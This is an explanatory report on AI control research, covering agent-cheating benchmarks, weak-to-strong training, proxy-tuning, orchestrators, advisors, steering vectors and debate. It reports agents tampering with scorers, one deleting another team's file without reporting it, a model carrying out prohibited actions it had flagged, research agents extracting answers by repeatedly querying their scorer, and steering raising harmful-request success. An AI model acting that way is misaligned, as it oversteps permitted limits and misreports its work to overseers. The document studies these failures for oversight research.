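In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

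| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable public models and cheats infrequently, so great capability doesn't have to mean frequent cheating. Google's models cheat at rates from 8 to almost 63 percent, which suggests the details of training matter a lot. But these rates reflect everything that went into each model, including the examples it imitated and the tests it practised on, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from reward models.

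A measured rate of cheating may also be low partly because some cheating went unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI warned the harm could grow even if the rate stays constant, since more capable models may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to detect.

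In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. More training on what the rules are would not obviously have helped, because the model had already recognized the problem.

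## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A goal system can label examples for the planner to learn from, instead of scoring the planner's answers. If the goal system knows less than the planner, some of its labels will be wrong, with no indication of which. Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels almost always became more accurate than the weaker models, so they did not learn all of the mistakes in the labels.

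### The original experiment

For each task, the researchers did three things.

1. They trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Its score is the ceiling.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

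PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model).

If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right, the student gets 72 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches the weak model and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. It doesn't reflect how wide the gap is, so a student that improves from 60 to 61 percent scores 0.5 if the ceiling is 62 percent.

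The experiments covered three kinds of task. In 22 language tasks, the models answered questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the tone of a text. In chess puzzles, they had to name the best move. In reward modelling, they predicted which of several ChatGPT answers people had preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
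| Language | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | a confidence loss |
| Chess | near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 40% at best when the gap was small | intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra training on the conversations, without the preference labels |

The *confidence loss* is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the label contradicts it. Suppose the weak model puts the chance of "true" at 30 percent and the student puts it above 50 percent. Rounding the student's answer up to 100 percent and weighting it equally with the label gives a training target of 65 percent instead of 30. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly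 80 percent. When the student was small, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

In chess, students learned well from a slightly weaker teacher and badly from a much weaker one. Training in steps, with each model labelling data for a somewhat larger one, therefore helped. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. There, the extra training on conversations added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained.

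The poor result in reward modelling matters most for steering, because a reward model serves as another model's goal system. With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less in chess. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, a 2026 paper, notes that weak supervision still typically recovers only part of the gap.

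### Why a student can beat its teacher

A large language model is trained on text that includes many film reviews, so it probably represents whether a review is favourable before anyone trains it to classify reviews. The teacher's labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction to classify by, and a narrow channel can carry that information.

The student is more likely to learn the teacher's mistakes if they follow a simple pattern. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 300 wrong at random. Judging each review correctly would still match 700 of the labels, and no other simple rule is likely to match more. But if the teacher labels reviews unfavourable exactly when they contain the word "not", checking for that word matches every label, and the student may learn to do that instead.

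Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although larger models have more capacity to memorize them. But the students still copied some mistakes. With plain training, a student often agreed with its teacher on more questions than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, the student must share the teacher's mistakes on at least 10 percent.

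Another experiment used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes trained on correct answers were right 72 percent of the time on average with the original large model, and 78 percent after that model had trained on the weak labels. Training the whole large model on correct answers gave 82 percent. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to find in the large model's internal activity, which is good evidence that such labels bring out knowledge the model already has.

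Too much training can undo the benefit. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed correct answers to identify that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, based on theory, against training the student for too long. Its bounds depend on how accurate the teacher is and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy.

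### What disagreement with the teacher tells us

A student that beats its teacher has to disagree with it somewhere. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the amount of disagreement also guarantees a minimum improvement. If we measure errors and disagreement as average squared differences, then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

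The proof treats each possible predictor as a point in space. The student can represent only some of these points, which we can picture as a line. Training moves the student to the point on the line closest to the teacher. Suppose the truth is at 0 on the line, and the teacher is 3 units along the line and 4 units above it. The teacher's squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. The student ends up directly below the teacher, so their squared disagreement is 4² = 16 and the student's squared error is 3² = 9. The student keeps only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent.

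This requires the truth to be on the line, and training to find the closest point. The student's possible predictors must also form a *convex* set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. This last condition holds if training changes only the final layer of a network. Without such conditions, disagreement could be a bad sign. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general bound, under which the student's error in the same example is at most (√25 + √16)² = 81.

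Other researchers have relaxed the theorem's conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to error measures used for classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity condition and still finds that greater disagreement can go with a larger gain.

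The geometry also implies that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If we move the teacher in the example to a point on the line, 5 units from the truth, its error is still 25, but the student can now copy it completely and gains nothing. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) develops this point for students that learn by linear methods. In one of its examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. A student can do worse than its teachers when it can't represent part of the truth. If that part adds 2 to the student's error whatever the labels are, the student would get these results by copying 1 point of the teachers' error in the first case and 4 in the second.

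Li and Cai also show that a developer may be unable to tell whether the training worked. They construct two worlds in which the same teacher gives the same labels to the same inputs and the same student results, so only the correct answers differ. The student's squared error is 1 point higher than the teacher's in one world and 3 points lower in the other. A developer can't tell the two worlds apart with any amount of unlabelled data, but can with correct labels. The number of correct labels needed to choose among several teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation. This is fairly encouraging for a small goal system, because it may need only a modest number of answers that it knows are right.

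### What the student has to know already

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how much a student must know before it can benefit from weak labels. In their mathematical model, the student has to learn a direction in a space with many dimensions. If its starting direction is random, it is almost at right angles to the correct one. With 10,000 dimensions, it is typically about half a degree from a right angle. For the difficult kind of task they consider, a student that starts there fails to learn the correct direction even if all its labels are correct.

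Pre-training can move the starting point close enough for weak labels to help. If r is the student's distance from the truth, the pull towards the truth is at least

μr² − φr,

where μ describes how strongly correct labels would pull and φ is the largest bias that the teacher's mistakes can add. This is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ. With μ at 2 and φ at 0.4, the labels reliably improve the student until it is 0.2 units from the truth, and after that there is no guarantee. A teacher with twice the bias would lose its guaranteed influence at twice the distance. The starting region that the theory covers is tiny, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around the truth in three worked cases, although in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

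Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of versions of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions failed to beat their teachers, but later ones succeeded. The researchers describe this change as a phase transition, like water freezing. Students also did better when they represented concepts as directions in their internal activity, which a linear probe can read.

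*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses how training brings out such knowledge in a two-layer network. Before this training, the student has already narrowed the right direction for each task down to a small region with s dimensions. Training on weak labels then finds the direction in a number of steps that grows roughly as s^1.5, regardless of how many dimensions the whole space has. It also preserves what the student had learned about other tasks, which ordinary training on the target task can damage if the tasks are similar. However, the two methods use different inputs as well as different labels, so we can't credit the weak labels alone with preserving the other knowledge.

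A student can sometimes beat its teacher without being bigger or better informed. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher can do so if the number of labels is in a middle range, because a limited supply of labels can filter out more error than truth. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the teacher. If both are linear models with 1,000 adjustable numbers, for example, 1,000 independent labels are enough for the student to copy its teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

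When the student has more features than the teacher, the bottleneck can be the number of labels or the number of features, whichever is scarcer. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which too many teacher-labelled examples also eventually removed the student's advantage. More feedback from a flawed goal system can therefore make a planner worse.

These results don't show how well the method would work for knowledge that people don't have. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had probably seen many of the tasks, or similar ones, in human writing. A superhuman model's most useful knowledge might never have appeared in any text, which could make it harder to bring out. In a small test of this, they used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label pictures for a newer vision model that had been trained without labels. The newer model still did much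 better than AlexNet.

### Failures where the teacher is ignorant

People often make systematic mistakes, and a model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting them. Such a model could learn to say what a person would say instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues think their experiments may understate this danger, because their student models were not pre-trained to imitate small language models.

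Using several teachers helps with some of these mistakes. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to grade each step of an argument about biology. They collected labels from several automated judges and sorted the labels by whether the judges agreed about a step and whether they also agreed about similar steps. This gave competitive results with fewer labelled steps. But when all the judges make the same mistake, the wrong label looks reliable. Ensembles of reward models have the same problem.

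Unfamiliar data cause a more basic failure. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that plain training often left the student worse than its teachers when the data changed. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several teachers while it trains the student. It beat the alternatives by more than 30 percent on unfamiliar data, and gave more weight to the more accurate teachers. Li and Cai's result suggests that favoring the more accurate teachers won't always be best.

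In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when another goal competes with the teacher's labels. A weak teacher model trained a stronger student to prefer harmless answers, while the researchers either rewarded the student for harmful choices or also trained it to be helpful, which sometimes conflicts with being harmless. The competing goal made the student get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

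Their *deception score* is the share of these new mistakes that fall on questions where a strong model is confident of the right answer and the weak model is not, which leaves the weak teacher badly placed to catch them. In the reward modelling experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the weakest teacher. As the gap in ability widened, the scores rose faster than the share of such questions did. Putting an intermediate model between teacher and student lowered the scores, but only partly.

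Yang and colleagues suspect that stronger models are more prone to deceive, but there may be a simpler explanation. When the teacher is unsure about a question, its labels are near 50 percent or contradict one another, so they influence the student only weakly. A competing goal would then have the most influence on such questions. The researchers also tried using only correct labels that the teacher was confident about, and this didn't help. That fits the simpler explanation too, because the student then gets no labels on the questions the teacher finds hard. Even without intent to deceive, the effect is bad for control, because mistakes concentrate where the supervisor is least able to see them.

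Osooli and colleagues looked for a warning sign of such mistakes. They counted cases where the strong model was confidently wrong while the weak model was close to undecided, across four combinations of training methods and two sets of human judgments. Of the statistics they compared, the variance of the strong model's scores was most closely associated with these cases. They suggest using it as an early warning, although a supervisor could not tell from a high variance which answers are wrong.

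### AI agents that improved the method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers was better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000.

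One of their methods, which scored 0.93, searches inside the student for a signal that reverses when the two answers swap places, as a signal for "the first answer is better" should. The method can find this signal without labels, but it needs them to determine whether the signal means the first answer is better or worse. It chooses the meaning that agrees with most of the weak labels, which takes only one bit of information from them. Later steps also use the weak labels, but rely on them much less where they contradict the signal.

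Another method, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's prediction. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being better, and the teacher picks B but is right 60 percent of the time on such examples. The odds for A are then (0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6), or about 2.7 to 1, so the student trains on a label that gives A a 73 percent chance.

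The score of 0.97 probably overstates the progress, because the agents used tricks that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in their score. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both teacher and student unnecessary.

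Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, with the coding score about twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues think this happened because the base model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for a one-word choice, and think letting it reason first might help.

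Agents have since worked on goals closer to alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they developed training methods against ten known faults, including flattery and deception. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### Mistakes and unusual wishes

Most of these experiments have a right answer that doesn't depend on the teacher. In chess, for example, the best move is the same whatever the teacher's label, so a student that overrules a bad label has improved. But a goal system determines what counts as good, so its signal can't be wrong in the same way. If someone is hungrier than usual and a planner serves a normal portion because the hunger looks like an error, the planner has stopped following the signal rather than found a better way to follow it.

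Suppose a person with a peanut allergy labels every recipe that contains peanuts as bad. A model trained on thousands of cookbooks may treat these labels as a systematic mistake, and a confidence loss would push it back towards its own prediction that satay is good. Techniques that help a student avoid copying its teacher's errors could therefore also make it ignore its teacher's unusual preferences. The finding that larger students agree less with their teachers' errors is desirable if the labels report facts, but if they express preferences, it could mean that control weakens as the planner grows.

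Burns and colleagues scored students against the correct answers. A test of steering would instead change the teacher's preferences and check whether the student's preferences change too. Researchers could train a small model to have a consistent but uncommon preference, such as for recipes without peanuts, and use its labels to train students of increasing size, with and without the confidence loss. If the largest students adopted the preference and applied it to dishes that were new to the teacher, the method would pass a much harder test than recovering known answers.

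Even then, the labels would influence students only during training, and these students mostly have no established goals of their own to defend. Yang and colleagues added a competing goal, but it came from the training, not from the student. The students also couldn't change their labels. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study were closer to being able to do so, because they could query the system that scored them, and some used it to extract the answers.

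## Small components that direct larger models as they run

Labels and scores stop influencing a model when its training ends, but a small component can keep influencing a large model by changing its word scores, instructions or internal activity as it runs. People usually take this approach because companies rarely let customers retrain their best models. It also lets a goal system change its signal from one request to the next.

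### Adding a small model's preferences to a large model's

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a score and converting the scores into probabilities. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues shifted these scores using two small models. One is an ordinary pre-trained model, and the other is the same model after extra training, for instance in answering questions helpfully. *Proxy-tuning* adds the difference between them to the large model's score for each word:

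s = s_large + (s_tuned − s_untuned).

Suppose someone with a peanut allergy has tuned a small model to avoid peanuts, and a large model is about to name a dish.

| Next word | Large model | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| satay | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 67% | 4% |
| curry | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 24% | 84% |
| soup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9% | 11% |

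The small model can know much less about food than the large one. If its tuned and untuned versions overrate soup equally, the error cancels, and only the changes made by tuning affect the large model.

Liu and colleagues used a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to guide untuned models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Averaged over five measures, this closed 91.1 percent of the gap between the 13-billion model and its fully tuned version, and 88.1 percent of the gap for the 70-billion model.

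The results varied widely around these averages. The guided 70-billion-parameter model stopped producing toxic text, and it beat the fully tuned version on open-ended questions that test truthfulness. But on arithmetic problems it closed only 53 percent of the gap, compared with 77 percent for the 13-billion model. On one programming test, guidance from a small code model closed 71 percent of the gap at 13 billion parameters but only 32 percent at 70 billion, where the guided model was barely better than the small code model on its own.

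So a small pair seems to pass on style better than skill. When Liu and colleagues tuned the small model on arithmetic solutions that put the final answer after four hash marks, over 99.7 percent of the guided models' solutions used that format, although the large models had never trained on it. This is encouraging for steering, because a goal system needs to convey what to aim for, and the planner can supply the skill.

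The large model can't block the guidance, because it is added after the model has produced its scores. But the model's top choice can still stay ahead if its lead is large enough. If satay had led curry by 10 points, the 4-point swing in the table would have left satay ahead by 6, or odds of about 400 to 1. Users can strengthen the guidance by multiplying the difference by a larger number, and Liu and colleagues found that adjusting this strength smoothly trades one desired quality against another.

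The small pair also has to detect how each word bears on the goal. If a harmful plan consists of a thousand lines of code that each look normal, the tuned and untuned models may score every line alike, and the difference between their scores then won't reveal the harm.

The original method needs models that divide text into the same tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by working with bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. A pair of models with 1 billion parameters guided Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from a different developer. The combination beat both the untuned large model and the tuned small one.

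*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference for training. The large model writes its own answers and learns to match, at each word, the probabilities that guidance would have given it. An 8-billion-parameter student learned mathematics this way from the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after it was trained on mathematics problems. The student's average score on four competition tests rose from 17.0 to 51.8. The trained small model scored 48.8, and a student that learned to imitate it directly scored 46.5.

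Even two models without special training helped the student. They had 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and scored 14.9 and 1.7, but guiding the student with the difference between the two models raised its score to 23.0. Multiplying that difference by too large a number made the student worse on most tests.

After this training, the student no longer needs the small models, so it takes less compute to run than a guided model. But the person with the allergy could switch proxy-tuning off when cooking for someone else, whereas a student trained on the preference would need retraining. The student was also only twice the size of its main teacher, so the result is weak evidence about much larger planners.

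### Choosing who does the work

A small model can also hand work to larger ones. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter *orchestrator* to solve problems by calling search engines, code interpreters and other models, including GPT-5. For up to 50 turns, it alternates between reasoning and calling a tool.

Its reward is zero if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, the reward combines correctness, cost, speed and the use of tools the user prefers, weighted by the user's preferences. Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else a weight of 0. In a batch that includes some failures, a correct answer earns 1 if its run was the most expensive and 1.5 if its run was the cheapest.

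The next table compares this orchestrator with other arrangements on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects), FRAMES (factual research questions) and τ²-Bench (tasks that require calling software functions). Costs and times are averages for the first two tests.

| Arrangement | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
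| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Untrained 8B model directing others | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Trained 8B orchestrator | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

GPT-5 directed other models badly because it gave most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The untrained small model did better by relying on GPT-5, but it cost nearly three times as much as the trained orchestrator. Assigning a task well is evidently a different skill from doing it well. The trained orchestrator also outscored the other arrangements when tested with larger models it had not used in training, although every arrangement scored lower with those models.

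Sakana AI's Conductor gives its workers more detailed direction. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained the Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write plans of up to five steps. Each step names a worker, gives it a subtask in ordinary language and lists which earlier answers the worker may read. The training reward is 0 if the software can't read the plan, 0.5 if the plan leads to a wrong answer and 1 if it leads to the right one.

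After training on only 960 problems, the Conductor averaged 77.3 on seven tests, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, its best worker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 87.5 and its best worker scored 84.8. A 3-billion-parameter version learned to choose the same workers but did worse on programming problems because it wrote poorer instructions. Choosing a worker therefore seems to require less knowledge than instructing it.

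Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two commercial successors. In the faster one, Fugu, a small added component reads the orchestrator's internal state and picks a worker for each input, but writes no instructions. Fugu Ultra writes plans like the Conductor's. It scored 73.7 on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, and clearly led Opus on several other programming tests. It led Opus only narrowly on Humanity's Last Exam, 50.0 to 49.8, and GPT-5.5 beat it on a test of finding information in long texts.

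Fugu Ultra's developers also found that the first large worker to act could set the course for all the others, which then added little. To prevent this, they now hide each worker's actions from the rest during a plan, unless the orchestrator grants access.

In September 2026 Sakana AI added a cheaper system, Fugu Max, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. According to the company's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), Fugu Max's output price is 40 to 60 percent below those of comparable single models. The new Fugu Ultra scored 48.3 on a test of reading charts, compared with 29.5 for Anthropic's Fable 5, which is not one of the models it directs. Sakana AI presents orchestration as a way to avoid depending on any one supplier, but The Decoder (2026) points out that the system still depends on the models in its pool.

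An orchestrator's own ability still matters. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter orchestrator often cost more and did worse than one with 397 billion, because weaker orchestrators tend to need more exchanges and repeat work. Orchestrators can be trained to judge when a strong worker is worth paying for. In *E³-Orch* (2026), training raised the share of calls that one orchestrator sent to its cheaper worker from 59 to 75 percent on mathematics problems, but lowered it from 55 to 32 percent on simulated household tasks.

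None of these orchestrators chooses the goal of the work. The user asks the question, and in training, results were checked against a known answer or by a separate judge. High scores for the whole system show that a small model can manage larger ones, but not that it can give them their goals.

Su and colleagues' tests of user preferences come closer. Some users, for example, prefer local search for privacy, while others want the wider reach of the internet. Su and colleagues added such preferences to Humanity's Last Exam, and the trained orchestrator scored 46.7 for following them, while GPT-5 scored 34.6 in the same role. This is evidence that a user can steer the orchestrator's choice of tools. To test whether the orchestrator steers its workers, researchers could train one Conductor to value short programs and another to value readable ones, then give both the same workers and compare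 the code.

If a worker does a subtask badly or does something else entirely, the orchestrator can try another. When Nielsen and colleagues let a version of the Conductor review its first attempt, it moved work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini on a programming test where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly. This fails if every worker has the same fault, or if the orchestrator can't detect bad work, which becomes more likely as the workers become more capable relative to it.

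### Advice that a large model may not need

An advisor gives one large model advice on how to approach each request, and the large model does the work. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to write this advice by rewarding them for the large model's results. In one experiment, each request named one of five users and asked for a review. Each user had a preferred length, between 10 and 1,000 words, which neither model was given at the start.

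A 7-billion-parameter advisor learned these preferences from the rewards alone. With its advice, GPT-4o mini earned 0.94 out of a possible 1, more than when it received a list of everyone's preferences. The researchers also tested preferences about reading level and how to explain mathematics. When they paired the advisors with GPT-5, which had not been used in training, it scored 85 to 100 percent of the maximum, up from 40 to 60 percent. Changing the user's name changes the advice and then the review, so the larger model's behaviour follows the small model's advice.

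Advice about how to do a task loses its usefulness sooner as larger models improve. On translation of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers and little written material, an advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8. The same advisor raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, because little of the advice was new to GPT-5. On standard mathematics problems, advice didn't help even GPT-4o mini.

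A stronger model can still need specialised help. On tax calculations, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2 to 85.6 percent, though the test used only 25 tax cases. But the contrast between translation and reviews suggests that a small goal system should specialise in a particular person's preferences. As a planner grows, it may learn Kalamang by itself, but it can't work out from general ability alone how long a review that person likes.

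Large models also follow bad advice. Before training, the tax advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8 to 52.0 percent. An untrained advisor that told a coding agent to be efficient reduced its average steps from 19.1 to 13.7, but the share of problems the agent solved fell from 61.2 to 52.6 percent. With the trained advisor, the agent averaged 14.4 steps and solved as many problems as it had without advice.

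Good advice changes nothing when an agent already does what it recommends. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds suitable flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice to look the number up fixes that fault, whereas better advice about searching describes what the agent already does. An advisor that learns from both corrections may get worse at giving the advice the agent needs.

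Their mathematical model shows how. Suppose the advisor chooses between good and poor advice. When advice matters, corrections favour the good advice with odds of 4 to 1, and when it doesn't, they favour neither. Learning settles at the average of the log-odds. If all the remaining corrections come from cases where advice matters, the advisor ends up giving the good advice 80 percent of the time. If half come from cases where it doesn't, that falls to 67 percent.

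AdviSD therefore measures how much each piece of advice changes the advisor's prediction of what the large model did, and learns mostly from advice that changes it a lot. With 8-billion-parameter advisors for Gemini and Claude, this method beat training on reward alone by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points on a test of tool use. The measure is indirect, because an advisor could wrongly predict that its advice mattered. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) uses a more direct check at a later stage, keeping the version of the advisor that most improves the larger model's results on held-out examples rather than the version whose advice best matches a teacher's.

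None of these tests gave the large model advice that conflicted with a strong aim. For example, writing a 50-word review instead of the usual 300 words conflicts with no such aim. But developers train their models to refuse some requests, and plain-text advice has no special power to override that training or any other strong aim the larger model might have. A harder test would give the large model an aim that conflicts with the advice and measure how often it complies at different model sizes.

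### One direction in a large model's activity

The smallest steering component is a list of numbers. As a language model processes text, its activity at each layer is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Activation steering* pushes this point in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original activity, v is the *steering vector* and α sets its strength. A common way to find v is to run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, such as honest and dishonest answers, and average the differences in activity.

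The vector contains no knowledge of the world. People choose the examples, and the large model must already represent the trait. The vector resembles thirst, which shifts activity across a mouse's brain without specifying where the water is.

The average is only useful if the pairs' differences point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), points in nearly the same direction as each, with a cosine of 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32, so the vector describes neither pair well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that this similarity in direction predicts how well steering works. Variation in direction, rather than length, explained most of the unreliability.

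*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the effect of the same vector may weaken or reverse when the input changes. Such a vector fails the second test, which is whether steering carries over to new situations. A reversal is worse than no effect because increasing the steering strength makes the error larger.

Steering can also have side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examined six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In one with 14 billion, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4 to 42 percent. This appears to happen because steering vectors overlap with the direction the model uses for refusing requests. Removing the overlapping part reduced this effect. In the mouse experiments, by contrast, the direction for thirst was almost at right angles to the directions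 for the odours, so thirst could change without being confused with a smell.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The side effects were also predictable, so developers could check for likely harm before using a steering vector.

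Steering doesn't always damage general ability. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates a model's activity within a plane instead of adding a vector to it, and mostly preserved scores on standard tests. The main exception was a 3-billion-parameter model, which did worse at some rotation angles, probably because several traits shared the plane, a problem that affects smaller models more. A larger planner might therefore be easier to steer without harming its general ability, although one exception is weak evidence for a trend.

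The large model cannot refuse a vector, because the vector directly changes the model's internal activity. The model's later layers still process the altered activity, though, and further training could teach them to cancel the change if doing so earned more reward. The vector would not adjust in response. Unlike hunger neurons, which quieten when food appears, it stays at the same strength until a person or another program changes it, so something else has to determine when the large model needs steering and how much.

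## Small models that check larger ones

A component that decides when a large model needs correcting has to recognise a bad answer, which is often much easier than producing a good one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. If checking stays this easy as planners grow, a small goal system could keep control by checking their work.

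Sometimes a checker can even test a claim about something it can't perceive. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, his friend can answer correctly every time. If they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

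Computer scientists call such a test an *interactive proof*. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited time can question an all-powerful prover to check the answer to any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if that would take longer than the age of the universe. In the ball test, the coin toss has to stay secret, because if the friend could see behind the man's back, she would pass every round even with two identical balls.

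### Letting two strong models argue

Most questions people want to ask an AI don't have the precise mathematical form these proofs need. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a version for human judges. Two AI models answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner earns reward.

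"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a human judge about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever would defeat the other.

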